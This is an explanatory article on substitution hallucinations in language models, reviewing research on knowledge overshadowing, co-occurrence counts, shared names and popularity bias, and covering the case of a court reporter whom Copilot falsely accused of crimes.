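# Why language models give obscure entities the facts of famous ones

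## What it means for a wrong fact to be borrowed

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage will continue. They answer many factual questions correctly but also produce fluent false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Some of these statements are true of someone or something else, usually better known than the subject of the question.

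Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. They asked a chat model from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, to name a very famous African researcher in machine learning. It named Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian born in Paris. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, another Chinese model, who wrote a paper called "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". It credited Kaplan, whose different paper on scaling laws is much better known. The second example is less clear because the printed answer is "Kaplan, Yi Tay", and Yi Tay is the first author of the paper they asked about, so the model may have given the borrowed name alongside the right one.

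In *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It* (2026), the blogger shubhamg described asking Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's flagship model, about an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld* in which Jerry dates a police officer and takes a lie-detector test. The blogger had correctly said that Jerry took the test. The model replied that it was George, the show's habitual liar, and attributed George's best-known line to Jerry. It also called the police officer Gwen, the name of a girlfriend of Jerry's from an episode three seasons later. Given the blogger's original message, typing errors included, the model made this false correction in 19 of 30 attempts. When asked plainly which character takes the test, it answered wrongly once in 180 attempts. This is one fact about one episode, so it is weak evidence of how often models make such errors, but it does show that a model can name the wrong character even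 when it is able to name the right one.

### How a language model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training first adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities, so that each token that actually came next in a very large body of text gets a higher probability. Developers then usually train the model further on human ratings of its answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) points out that neither stage guarantees that the output is true.

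A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Each layer revises the hidden states from the layer below, using a mechanism called attention to bring in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens. The last token's hidden state at the top of the stack determines the probabilities for the next token.

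Researchers usually break a fact into a subject, a relation and an attribute. In "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", the subject is Marie Curie, the relation is "born in" and the attribute is Warsaw. A language model doesn't keep a row for Curie with a column for her birthplace, as a database would. The parameters that raise the probability of "Warsaw" after "Marie Curie was born in" also contribute to many other predictions, about other physicists, other Poles and other birthplaces. As a result, the model can give another entity's attribute in place of the right one.

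### Substitution errors and their four routes

A substitution error is a false answer about one entity that is true of another, or that is the usual answer for something associated with it. The donor is the better-known entity that the wrong attribute comes from. In the scaling-law example, the donor is Kaplan, who wrote a famous paper on scaling laws but not the one in question.

Existing classifications of hallucination mostly go by what the error looks like. Li and colleagues distinguish "conflation of facts" (merging separate pieces of information into one story), "misattribution" (crediting the wrong source), and errors that name the wrong entity, such as calling Edison the inventor of the telephone. Substitution errors appear in all three categories because they are defined by where the wrong answer came from. That is a claim about causes, so it needs more support than a resemblance.

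A donor can get into an answer by at least four routes. It may co-occur with the subject, appearing in the same documents or passages. In 2023 ChatGPT described Brian Hood, who had exposed an Australian bribery scandal, as one of its convicted perpetrators; shubhamg notes the resemblance to the Seinfeld swap. Hood's name often appears in accounts of the scandal, and the role usually associated with a scandal is that of the perpetrator.

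A model can also borrow a fact because two entities share a name. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) notes that "Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle depending on the context. Sometimes two people share a full name. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) reports an automated pipeline that wrongly merged two women called Eleonora Gonzaga, one who lived from 1493 to 1550 and married a Duke of Urbino, and another who married the Holy Roman Emperor Ferdinand II in 1622. After such a merger, every fact about the empress becomes a fact about the duchess. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a benchmark built on people of the Mongol world, includes five pairs of different people with identical names. Five models, given only the names, got none of the five pairs right. This result was almost inevitable, because the information needed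 to tell two people with identical names apart has to come from something other than the name.

The wrong attribute may also be the usual answer to that kind of question. Bengio is a standard reply to a request for a famous machine-learning researcher, whatever else the request specifies. Zhang and colleagues built the same imbalance into one of their training sets, where the answer to "Where did this event happen?" was mostly New York City and only rarely Barcelona. A name can also trigger a default answer. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out that a model may correctly complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" either because it has stored the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. Such shortcuts are right most of the time, so training that rewards good predictions will tend to strengthen them, even though they give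 the wrong answer for a person with a Swedish-sounding name who was born in Chile.

Finally, the donor may appear in the prompt itself. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models to choose. One example describes a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and the candidates are Einstein and Fermi. A model picks Einstein if it follows the strong link between him and relativity and ignores the "not". Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the candidates were identified by name alone.

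A model guessing at random between two candidates would also be wrong half the time, so the error rate alone is not evidence of borrowing. The experiment's separate questions about the deciding facts are more telling. In many cases the model answered these correctly and still chose the wrong scientist, so a missing fact cannot explain those errors.

More than one route can apply to the same case. Einstein is in the prompt and is also the usual answer to questions about relativity. Kaplan's paper and Tay's both have "scaling laws" in their titles, and they belong to the same literature, so texts about either may well mention both.

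### Guesses and copied falsehoods

Two other kinds of wrong answer look much like borrowed facts. One is a guess. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". A model with no information about any Brenda Johnston may answer "Portland". Other people were born in Portland, but nothing connects them to this question. If this counted as borrowing, every wrong answer would be a substitution error. The boundary between a guess and the usual-answer route is not sharp, though. The answer is a guess if the city varies from name to name, but if the model gives Portland for hundreds of unfamiliar American names, then Portland is its default birthplace and the answer has a source.

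A model can also state a falsehood because its training text contains it. If many web pages say that Edison invented the telephone, a model that repeats the claim has learned its training text faithfully. To separate this kind of error from substitution, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on synthetic data containing only statements that counted as true. The models still gave the common answer to the rare prompt, though the data contained no false statement to copy. The researchers call this effect knowledge overshadowing, in which a frequent association suppresses the part of the prompt that should have led to a rarer answer.

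Substitution is much harder to tell from copying in models trained on the open web. In the Seinfeld error, the model may have substituted George because he is the show's liar, or it may have copied the mistake if enough fans had misremembered the episode in writing. shubhamg suspects that retellings have made the George version more familiar, which would fit both explanations. Nobody can tell which is right without searching the training text.

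### A test for borrowing

Calling a wrong answer "borrowed" is a claim that the donor, or a cue in the prompt that leads to the donor, caused it. A researcher can test this by changing or removing the suspected cue and checking whether the wrong answer changes with it. The expected result depends on the route by which the fact was borrowed.

| Suspected route | Change to make | Result that supports borrowing |
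|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Put an unrelated person in the subject's place | The wrong answer disappears |
| Shared name | Keep the description, change the shared part of the name | The wrong answer disappears |
| Usual answer | Remove the detail that should have ruled the answer out | The wrong answer stays as likely as before |
| Same prompt | Replace the famous rival with an obscure one | Errors become rarer |

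The usual-answer row runs the other way from the rest, and Zhang and colleagues turned it into a measurement. Let *X* be the question about a famous African researcher in machine learning, and *X′* the same question with "African" masked out. For any candidate answer *y* they compute

log [ *p*(*y* | *X*) / *p*(*y* | *X′*) ],

the logarithm of how much likelier *y* is with the word than without it. If "African" were doing its job, the ratio for Bengio would be well below one and the logarithm strongly negative, because the word ought to count against him. Suppose instead that his probability is 0.30 with the word and 0.33 without it. The logarithm is then about −0.1, and "African" has hardly touched the answer. The natural companion is to keep "African" and replace "machine learning" with, say, "marine biology". If Bengio vanishes, the field was what had brought him in.

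Bengio's family came from Morocco, so a defender of the model could say that it had found a researcher with African roots. The masking test can check that defence. If it were right, the word "African" should make Bengio more likely, and the logarithm should be positive.

Any change to a prompt alters more than the detail being tested, and some models are sensitive to trivial differences. In the Seinfeld study, with the chatbot's standard instructions in place, fixing the typing errors cut the false corrections from 14 in 30 to 5 in 30, even though nothing about Jerry or George had changed. A convincing test therefore repeats each version of the prompt many times and includes some changes that ought to make no difference.

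Cheang and colleagues applied the same idea inside the model. They blocked attention from the subject's tokens to the last token of the prompt, so that information about the subject could not directly reach the position where the model produces its answer. Then they measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. They counted a wrong answer as an "associated hallucination", one that depends strongly on the subject, if its shift exceeded the average shift for correct answers. The other wrong answers, like Portland, were unassociated. This kind of intervention requires access to the model's internals, so most of the evidence about mechanisms comes from open models of about 1 to 70 billion parameters. Cheang and colleagues used two of the smaller ones, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

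### Obama in Chicago

Their leading example fits the definition poorly. A model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", but he was born in Honolulu. Obama is extremely famous, and the wrong city comes from his own life rather than from another person's. He built his career in Chicago, and many texts mention the two together.

The wrong fact still counts as borrowed, but only under the second half of the definition. Chicago is the city usually associated with Obama, and the model gave it as the answer to a different question about him. The attribute moved between two relations of the same subject, so there is no donor in the strict sense.

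Blocking attention from "Barack Obama" should make both Chicago, the wrong birthplace, and Honolulu, the correct one, much less likely, because both answers depend on him. Showing that Chicago is misplaced, and not merely connected with him, requires keeping the subject fixed and changing the relation, for example from "born in" to "married in" or "worked in". If the model answers Chicago every time, the relation is contributing very little.

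The opposite mismatch also occurs. When a model answers "New York City" because most events in its training data happened there, blocking attention to the subject may not change the answer, and the attention test will then classify a real substitution as unassociated. Associated hallucinations and substitution errors therefore overlap only partly, and results about one do not automatically apply to the other.

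### Martin Bernklau and Copilot

Martin Bernklau reported for years on the courts around Tübingen in southern Germany. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to see how it would pick up his articles. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, it described him as a child molester, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a man who cheated widows. These were descriptions of defendants in cases he had covered. Copilot also gave his full address, his phone number and, on request, a route to his home.

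He had little success getting the claims corrected. Prosecutors rejected his criminal complaint because no real person had written the accusations. After a Bavarian data-protection official contacted Microsoft, the claims disappeared for about three days and then returned. Copilot later seemed to block his name altogether, which hides true facts about him as well as false ones. *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) still presents the case as an example of how hard it is to hold anyone accountable. Others may have more success. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports a ruling against Google over AI-written search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams, though Google disputes the ruling.

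The usual explanation of Bernklau's case is co-occurrence. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer, argues in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) that the words most strongly associated with Bernklau's name were those of the crimes he covered. This is plausible, but it assumes that his articles were in the training data, whose contents the companies have not disclosed. German court reports also commonly withhold the defendant's name, so the reporter's byline may have been the only full name on the page. That would make the mistake more likely, though this is conjecture.

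Copilot also searches the web, and the error may have arisen while the model was reading pages it had just retrieved. In that case the donor was in the prompt, and the training data may have played no part. Some details suggest this. Bernklau said that Copilot had found a play on his blog about the mass murderer Fritz Haarmann and named Bernklau as its author. *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that when The Decoder repeated the question, Copilot cited several unrelated videos, including one about the Nuremberg trials, which at least shows that search results were entering the answer.

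Bernklau ran something close to the test for borrowing. He entered the name and town of a criminal-court judge he knew, and Copilot named the judge as the perpetrator in a sexual-abuse case that the judge had decided a few weeks earlier. Because Copilot made the same error about another person, the error was probably not peculiar to Bernklau's name. But this was only one test, and the judgment was so recent that Copilot had probably found it by searching. Somebody would have had to ask the original question many times with search switched off to learn whether the model could have produced the accusations against Bernklau from its parameters alone.

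## Frequency, co-occurrence and shared names in the training data

Co-occurrence, the usual explanation of Martin Bernklau's case, is a claim about counts in the training data. Such claims tend to conflate how often the subject appears, how often the candidate answer appears, and how often the two appear together. These counts can favour different answers, and they explain different things. Subject frequency is the same for every answer to a given question, so it may explain why a model doesn't know a fact, but not why it gave one wrong answer instead of another.

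### An invented scientist and two universities

Suppose a soil chemist, Edda Korvin, has spent her whole career at the University of Tromsø, and her best-known co-author works at Harvard. Only 40 of the 100 million documents in a training set mention her. Twelve of those also mention Harvard, mostly because of the co-author, and six mention Tromsø. A model that relied on raw co-occurrence would place her at Harvard.

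But Harvard turns up everywhere, so some of its appearances alongside Korvin mean very little. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the number of shared documents with the number to expect if the two names were scattered independently:

PMI(*s*, *a*) = log₂ [ *p*(*s*, *a*) / ( *p*(*s*) × *p*(*a*) ) ]

Here *p*(*s*) is the share of documents that mention the subject, *p*(*a*) the share that mention the answer, and *p*(*s*, *a*) the share that mention both. A PMI of zero means the pair appears together as often as expected by chance, and each extra point doubles the ratio of actual to expected co-occurrence.

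| | Harvard | Tromsø |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that mention the university | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Documents that mention it and Korvin | 12 | 6 |
| Shared documents expected by chance | 0.4 | 0.002 |
| Actual number divided by expected number | 30 | 3,000 |
| PMI | 4.9 | 11.6 |

Tromsø has the highest PMI by a wide margin. The masking test from the previous section has the same form as PMI but uses the model's probabilities instead of document counts.

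PMI, however, overrates rare entities. If a village museum appears in only ten documents and one of them mentions Korvin, its PMI with her is 17.9, well above Tromsø's. Neither measure captures how the two names are related. The relevant count is the number of documents that state where Korvin worked, and few of the twelve Harvard documents would state that she worked there. Researchers can count names across billions of words fairly easily, but counting statements of a particular fact is much harder, so most studies use co-occurrence as a substitute.

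### How much the model has to go on

Subject frequency is the longest-established predictor of accuracy. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) cites two standard results from 2023 showing that models answer better when more of their training documents bear on the question and when the subject is more popular. Researchers usually measure popularity by Wikipedia page views because most developers do not publish their training data.

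Birthdays are an unusually clean example because a birthday can't be worked out from a name. In 2023 GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99% of the public figures whose names were most common in a large sample of web text, and for 23% of those whose names were rarest. GPT-3.5 scored 99% and 9%. GPT-4 gave 16 November 1960 as the birthday of Jacques Hanegraaf, a Dutch cyclist born on 14 December 1960. This may be only a guess, like Portland for Brenda Johnston. Low frequency explains why the model couldn't recall the right date, but it doesn't show that the wrong date came from someone else.

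The kind of error also changes as subjects become more famous. Cheang and colleagues sorted LLaMA-3-8B's answers by the subject's page views. In the least popular group, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations (wrong answers that depend strongly on the subject) and 94% were unassociated hallucinations. In the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated hallucinations therefore made up about 1% of all errors for obscure subjects and 29% for famous ones. For most obscure subjects, the name seems to have had little influence on the answer, which fits poorly with the simple explanation that obscure people mainly receive the facts of their own close associates.

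A frequent answer could fill that gap. *PretrainRL* (2026) argues that when one fact of a given type is hundreds of times more common than another, a model can do well in training by learning which answer usually goes with a relation, such as birthplace, and largely ignoring the subject. If so, the model's guess would depend on how often a city appears as a birthplace, which may be quite different from how often it appears in general.

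Frequency doesn't predict errors in every task. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports a correlation of only −0.04 between how often a medical concept appeared in the test set and how often models invented a code for it. However, frequency in the test set may be a poor guide to frequency in the training data.

### Frequent companions

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, asked whether models choose words that often appear with a subject over the correct answer. They used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and three smaller models because all four were trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of text. They took facts covering 41 relations from an existing test set and turned them into unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Canada is". Then they counted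 the Pile documents in which each subject appeared with each possible answer.

They also tested co-occurrence counts without a language model. They restricted the candidates to answers that were correct for some subject under the same relation, then chose the one that co-occurred most often with the subject in question. This gave the right answer for about 60% of the facts, and GPT-J did no better. Co-occurrence is therefore often a good guide to the truth.

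Favoring the answer that appears most often with a subject in the training data fails when that answer is wrong. Bell Labs belongs to Nokia, but GPT-J answered Google. Bell Labs appears with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744. GPT-J also said that the film director Yutaka Abe died in Tokyo (43 shared documents) instead of Kyoto (14). In 38% of GPT-J's failures, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right one did.

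In the other 62% of failures, the right answer co-occurred with the subject at least as often as the wrong answer GPT-J gave. On Kang and Choi's co-occurrence scale, which runs from 0 to 1, the right answers that GPT-J missed averaged 0.46 and the wrong answers it gave averaged 0.35. Raw co-occurrence therefore can't be the main reason for most of these errors.

Kang and Choi also found that the wrong answer co-occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did in 0% of failures when the right answer had the highest co-occurrence, and in 95% when it had the lowest. Much of this gap follows from the right answers' scores. In the top group the right answer scored 1.00, so no word could score higher, and in the bottom group it scored 0.01, so almost any word could. The wrong answers' scores are better evidence. They averaged 0.26 even in the bottom group, so when GPT-J missed a rare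 fact, it often gave a word with a substantial connection to the subject.

Kang and Choi found the same link between co-occurrence and accuracy in larger models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though they had to use the Pile as a stand-in for OpenAI's undisclosed training data. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) raised accuracy but did not remove the link. Leaving the most frequent pairs out of the fine-tuning set did not help with unseen rare facts.

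The counts come from string searches, which can't distinguish people who share a name. In one of their examples, GPT-J gave London as Tim Mitchell's birthplace. London appears with his name in 246 documents, while the correct answer, Detroit, appears with it in 19. But Tim Mitchell is a common name, so the 246 documents may well be about several different men.

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, labelled the entities in English Wikipedia before training models on it. The labels distinguish Buffalo the city from Buffalo the football team, and link phrases such as "the team" to the right entity. The researchers split the text into 10.5 million chunks and trained models of 170 million to 1 billion parameters on them. They could then look up every chunk in a model's training data that mentioned both entities in a given pair. In samples of the retrieved chunks, more than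 97% mentioned the right entity, compared with as few as 27% for the loosest form of string search.

LMEnt compared several predictors of accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. The number of training chunks that mentioned both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy better than page views or counts of either entity alone. The same pattern held for three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters that other groups had trained on much broader data. The largest LMEnt model answered 7.4% of the questions correctly overall, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together.

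This result concerns correct answers, and it doesn't show that the model favors words that often appear with the subject regardless of the relation. A chunk that mentions both Marie Curie and Warsaw often says that she was born there, so a high count may simply mean that the model had many chances to learn the fact. Another of the team's experiments counts against such a general preference. They put a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and checked whether the model would repeat it. If the model had this preference, it should have repeated a false answer more readily when that answer had often appeared with the subject. Instead, it was more likely to repeat a false answer that had *rarely* appeared with the subject.

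Exposure also only partly explained which facts the model knew. During training, the 1-billion-parameter model learned some facts whose subject and answer had appeared together at most ten times, and forgot others whose subject and answer had appeared together more than a thousand times. Among frequent facts, it did slightly better when the text named both entities instead of using pronouns or descriptions.

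### Names that evoke a famous bearer

A shared name can lead a model to bring a famous entity into an answer about an unrelated one. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, tested this with first names. When they gave GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model trained on web text, the single word "Donald", it assigned a 70.8% probability to "Trump" as the next word. The probability rose to 99.0% after "A new report from CNN says that Donald", and was still 34.1% after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald". Many other people share the name, which was about the fifteenth most common male name in the 1990 US census.

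Which famous person a first name brought up depended on the prompt and the training data. In the news prompt, the most likely next word was "Netanyahu" after "Benjamin" and "Rubio" after "Marco". In a prompt about a new biography, it was "Franklin" and "Polo". Given only a first name, GPT-2 XL supplied the surname of the expected news figure for 50.7% of the names on the researchers' list, while an older model trained on fiction never did. A model trained on Wikipedia was better at completing the names of historical figures than those of people in the news.

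Completing "Donald" with "Trump" isn't an error when the prompt mentions no other Donald. Shwartz and her co-authors therefore also wrote short passages about two people, each with a question the text answered, and swapped the names. The correct answer depended only on each person's role in the passage. But swapping the names changed which role RoBERTa-large chose in 9.8% of cases on average, and in 34.6% when one of the names was Hillary. A famous first name thus interfered even when the model had the facts it needed. Further training on a reading-comprehension dataset reduced the average to 7.7%. These models are small by current standards, so the rates are weak evidence about today's chatbots.

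### Whether models prefer famous answers

If popularity alone drew models towards wrong answers, replacing the wrong options in a multiple-choice question with more famous ones should make models do worse. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, built a benchmark called PopMCQ to test this. They took 12,210 questions from four datasets, had GPT-4o propose 20 wrong answers to each, and measured every answer's popularity by Wikipedia page views. In the baseline version, the three wrong options are chosen at random. In the "popular trap" version, all three are more popular than the correct answer, and in the "reverse" version, all three are meant to be less popular.

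In the trap, every wrong option is more popular than the truth, so any error must go to a more popular option. This design explains the researchers' finding that 99.8% of errors, on questions the models had shown they could answer, went to such an option. It also contributes to the negative correlation between being right and choosing a popular option, which was −0.89 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, an open model. A program choosing blindly would be right a quarter of the time, and its correlation would be −0.75 if popularity cleanly separated right options from wrong ones, without ties.

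Accuracy is a fairer measure, because nothing in the design fixes it in advance. These are the percentages of correct answers on the 874 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts:

| Model | Baseline | Popular trap | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2 | 31.1 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
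| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |

The trap did not reduce the open models' average accuracy, which was 42.5% in the baseline and 43.8% in the trap across all 22 models and four datasets. On EntityQuestions, which supplied more than three-quarters of the questions, all 22 models did better in the trap, by about six points on average. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous options are sometimes so irrelevant that a model can easily rule them out. That is reasonable, but it means the trap changes how plausible the options are as well as how popular they are, and the two effects could be masking each other.

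Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost 6.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 7.4, both released in 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini lost 5.6. These drops are the study's best evidence that popular options mislead models. With 874 questions, they are too large to dismiss as noise. It is unclear why the scores of stronger models fell when those of weaker ones did not.

The reverse version is a fairly weak control because most of the correct answers were already obscure. When there were too few wrong options that were even more obscure, the benchmark used the baseline options instead. A full reversal of the trap should have produced a strongly positive correlation, but on MuSiQue the correlation averaged only 0.20, which suggests that many of the "reverse" questions were not really reversed.

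The appendix has two further checks on whether the models knew the answers. In one, five open models first answered the MuSiQue questions without seeing any options, and the researchers then gave each model the trap versions of the questions it had got right. The models chose the correct option only about half the time. The researchers do not give the baseline accuracy on the same questions, so the multiple-choice format, rather than popularity, may be to blame. Gemma-2-9B's results point to the format. Its trap accuracy was 33.5% on questions it had just answered correctly and 33.6% on the full set, so knowing the answer apparently made no difference to which option it picked.

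The other check found that in 29% of trap errors, the same model had answered the reverse version correctly. Abdallah and colleagues take this as direct confirmation that popularity caused many of the errors, but they count changes in only one direction. Their figures for EntityQuestions imply that changing the options altered many answers and helped more often than it hurt. When the trap's popular options replaced the baseline's random ones, about 13% of answers went from right to wrong and about 19% went from wrong to right.

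In a more informative version, the right answer is "None of the above" and the wrong options are one very popular entity and two obscure ones. Models chose the popular entity 34% of the time and "None of the above" 11% of the time, which leaves 55% for the two obscure options, or about 27% each. Popularity seems to have a modest effect here, though the popular option may also have been slightly more plausible.

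### What counts can show about a single error

Even a real preference across thousands of questions would not explain any particular mistake. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) gives a case that seems to fit the co-occurrence explanation well. Asked which academic society the computer scientist Sarita Adve was elected to in 2020, a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) instead of the correct answer, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The study measured association with the Jaccard similarity, the number of documents containing both terms divided by the number containing at least one. The phrase "computer scientist" scored 0.0785 with the ACM and 0.0099 with the American Academy, and the study concludes that the association with her profession overrode her name.

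The numbers are compatible with that explanation, but the model may instead have retrieved a true fact about Adve, who had been a Fellow of the ACM since 2010, and attached it to the wrong year, much as "Chicago" is a true fact about Obama attached to the wrong relation. The similarity scores would be the same in either case. Asking the question again without the words "computer scientist" would be a more useful test, because the ACM should become a less likely answer if the profession had suggested it.

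A co-occurrence count of zero is more informative than a high count. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) presents a system that checks a model's draft against the model's training corpus and fetches documents if two names linked in the draft never appear together there. If no document mentioned both Korvin and Harvard, direct co-occurrence could hardly explain why a model placed her at Harvard, provided the search had caught every form of both names. On questions that the model got wrong, the check caught roughly half of the false sentences. In about 59% to 68% of those it missed, the two entities did appear together in the corpus, but in a different relation. A sentence blaming Bernklau for the crimes he reported on would pass this check because his name appears alongside those crimes.

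High counts help predict where errors will cluster and which suspected donor to test first. They can't settle what caused one wrong answer, because the same counts also contribute to many right ones. In GPT-J's training data, Google appears with Bell Labs three times as often as Nokia does, and this would be true even if GPT-J had answered correctly. Changing the prompt can show which cue the model used, but researchers have to change the frequencies in the training data and retrain the model to show that those frequencies gave the cue its strength.

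## How a frequent pattern outweighs the detail that identifies a rare case

Zhang and colleagues controlled how often each statement appeared in the training data, trained models on it, and measured how often the models answered a rarer question with the answer from a common statement. In their main example, a model was asked to name a famous singer in North Korea and answered Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. The word "singer" should have ruled him out, but it had too little effect on the answer.

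### Shared and distinguishing tokens

Knowledge overshadowing occurs when a model responds to a prompt about a rare case with the answer to a common, similarly worded one. The definition uses two sets of true statements that have most of their words in common. The common set contains *m* statements, all with the same answer, and the rare set contains *n* statements with a different answer. Words that appear in both sets are shared tokens, and words that differ between them are distinguishing tokens. In the rare-set prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing token is "singer", where a statement in the common set might have "leader".

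Relative popularity, *P*, is *m* divided by *n*. If the training data contain 50 common statements and 5 rare ones, *P* is 10. Relative length, *L*, is the number of tokens in the whole prompt divided by the number of distinguishing tokens. The North Korea prompt has seven tokens, counting each word as one, and only "singer" distinguishes it, so *L* is 7. With "opera singer" instead of "singer", two of the eight tokens would distinguish the prompt, and *L* would fall to 4.

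The relative hallucination rate, *R*, compares two proportions:

*R* = HR / RR

HR is the share of rare prompts that receive the common answer, RR is the share of common prompts that receive it, and *R* is HR divided by RR. If a model gives the common answer to 45% of rare prompts and 90% of common ones, *R* is 0.5. Dividing by RR adjusts for how well the model has learned the common answer, because it can't misplace an answer it hasn't learned. But *R* measures only one kind of error. A model that responds to every rare prompt with a random word has an *R* close to zero, so a low *R* doesn't show that the model knows the rare facts.

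### A logarithmic law

Zhang and colleagues found that *R* rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of *P*:

*R* = α log(*P* / *Pc*)

The constant α determines how steeply the error rises, and *Pc* is the ratio at which the predicted error is zero. The formula is logarithmic, so a fivefold increase in *P* from 2 to 10 adds as much error as a fivefold increase from 10 to 50. The first increase takes eight more common statements for each rare one and the second takes forty, so each additional common statement adds less error as the imbalance grows. The researchers fitted formulas of the same form to *L* and to model size, each with its own constants.

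The paper uses statements built from random tokens because real text can express a fact in too many ways to count. The experiments varied *P* from 2 to 100, *L* from 1 to 100, and model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, changing one factor at a time. The paper gives the size of the training data as 1.96 million tokens in one place and 19.6 million in another. It also says every model was trained from scratch on this data, but the appendix describes fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on it, so some of the larger models may already have been trained on ordinary text.

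The researchers then used the fitted curves to predict errors in models that they fine-tuned on English sentences. The tasks covered times, places, gender, negation, logic, arithmetic and altered proverbs. In one set of place questions with *P* = 5, the answer was Dubai for five events and Istanbul for the sixth. The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%, equivalent to predicting 54% when the measured rate is 50%. They were this close even though the curves were fitted to meaningless tokens, which suggests that imbalance can produce these errors whatever the sentences are about.

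They could not change the training data of commercial models, so they varied *L* through the prompt. They told GPT-4o that a dead cat had been put in Schrödinger's box and asked for the chance that it was alive. The model correctly answered 0%. When they described the box at greater length, still saying that the cat was dead, it answered 50%, as in the famous thought experiment. This is a single example, and the longer prompt also resembled the standard description more closely, so length may not have been the cause.

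### Why common patterns spread

Zhang and colleagues explain overshadowing as over-generalisation. After many examples of a common pattern, a model also applies it to prompts that only look similar. Their mathematical argument is an upper limit on the model's error with new prompts of the common kind:

error on new common prompts ≲ training error + 2μ × complexity + √( log(1/δ) / 2*m* )

Complexity measures how easily the model could fit random noise, and δ is the small probability that the limit fails. In the derivation, the factor μ shrinks as *L* grows. The last term shrinks as *m* grows, becoming ten times smaller when there are a hundred times as many common statements. The model should therefore learn the common pattern better when the pattern is frequent and the shared part of the prompt is long. Overshadowing also gets worse under these conditions.

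The argument has a gap because the limit applies only to common prompts. A model could learn the common pattern perfectly and still treat the rare prompts as exceptions. The formula also contains a square root of *m* and doesn't explain why the measured errors should follow a logarithm.

In an earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), much the same team increased weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small and usually helps a model generalise. The models then gave the common answer to rare prompts more often. Because the researchers changed the setting themselves, this result supports over-generalisation more directly than a matching trend would.

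### Where the law breaks down

A logarithmic law can't hold for every value of *P*, because a logarithm grows without limit and an error rate can't exceed 100%. Suppose *R* is 40% at *P* = 10 and 60% at *P* = 50. Each fivefold increase in *P* then adds 20 points, so the law predicts 100% at *P* = 1,250 and 120% at *P* = 6,250. It also predicts a negative rate below *Pc*. Imbalances of several thousand to one are probably common on the web, where a few people are very famous and most are hardly mentioned.

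The 2024 paper includes rates for several models trained on random tokens, and many of them are already near the ceiling. These are the values of *R* in per cent:

| Model | *P* = 10 | *P* = 25 | *P* = 50 | *P* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 63.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 92.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.3 | 88.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

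Under the logarithmic law, doubling *P* from 25 to 50 should add as much error as doubling it from 50 to 100. For Mistral-7B, the first doubling added 11.7 points and the second added 0.2. The second doubling added less than the first in eight of the nine models tested. On English questions about the dates of events, where error rates were much lower, the second doubling added more in four of five models. The law describes the middle of the range fairly well, but I would not use it to predict the error for a particular pair of facts.

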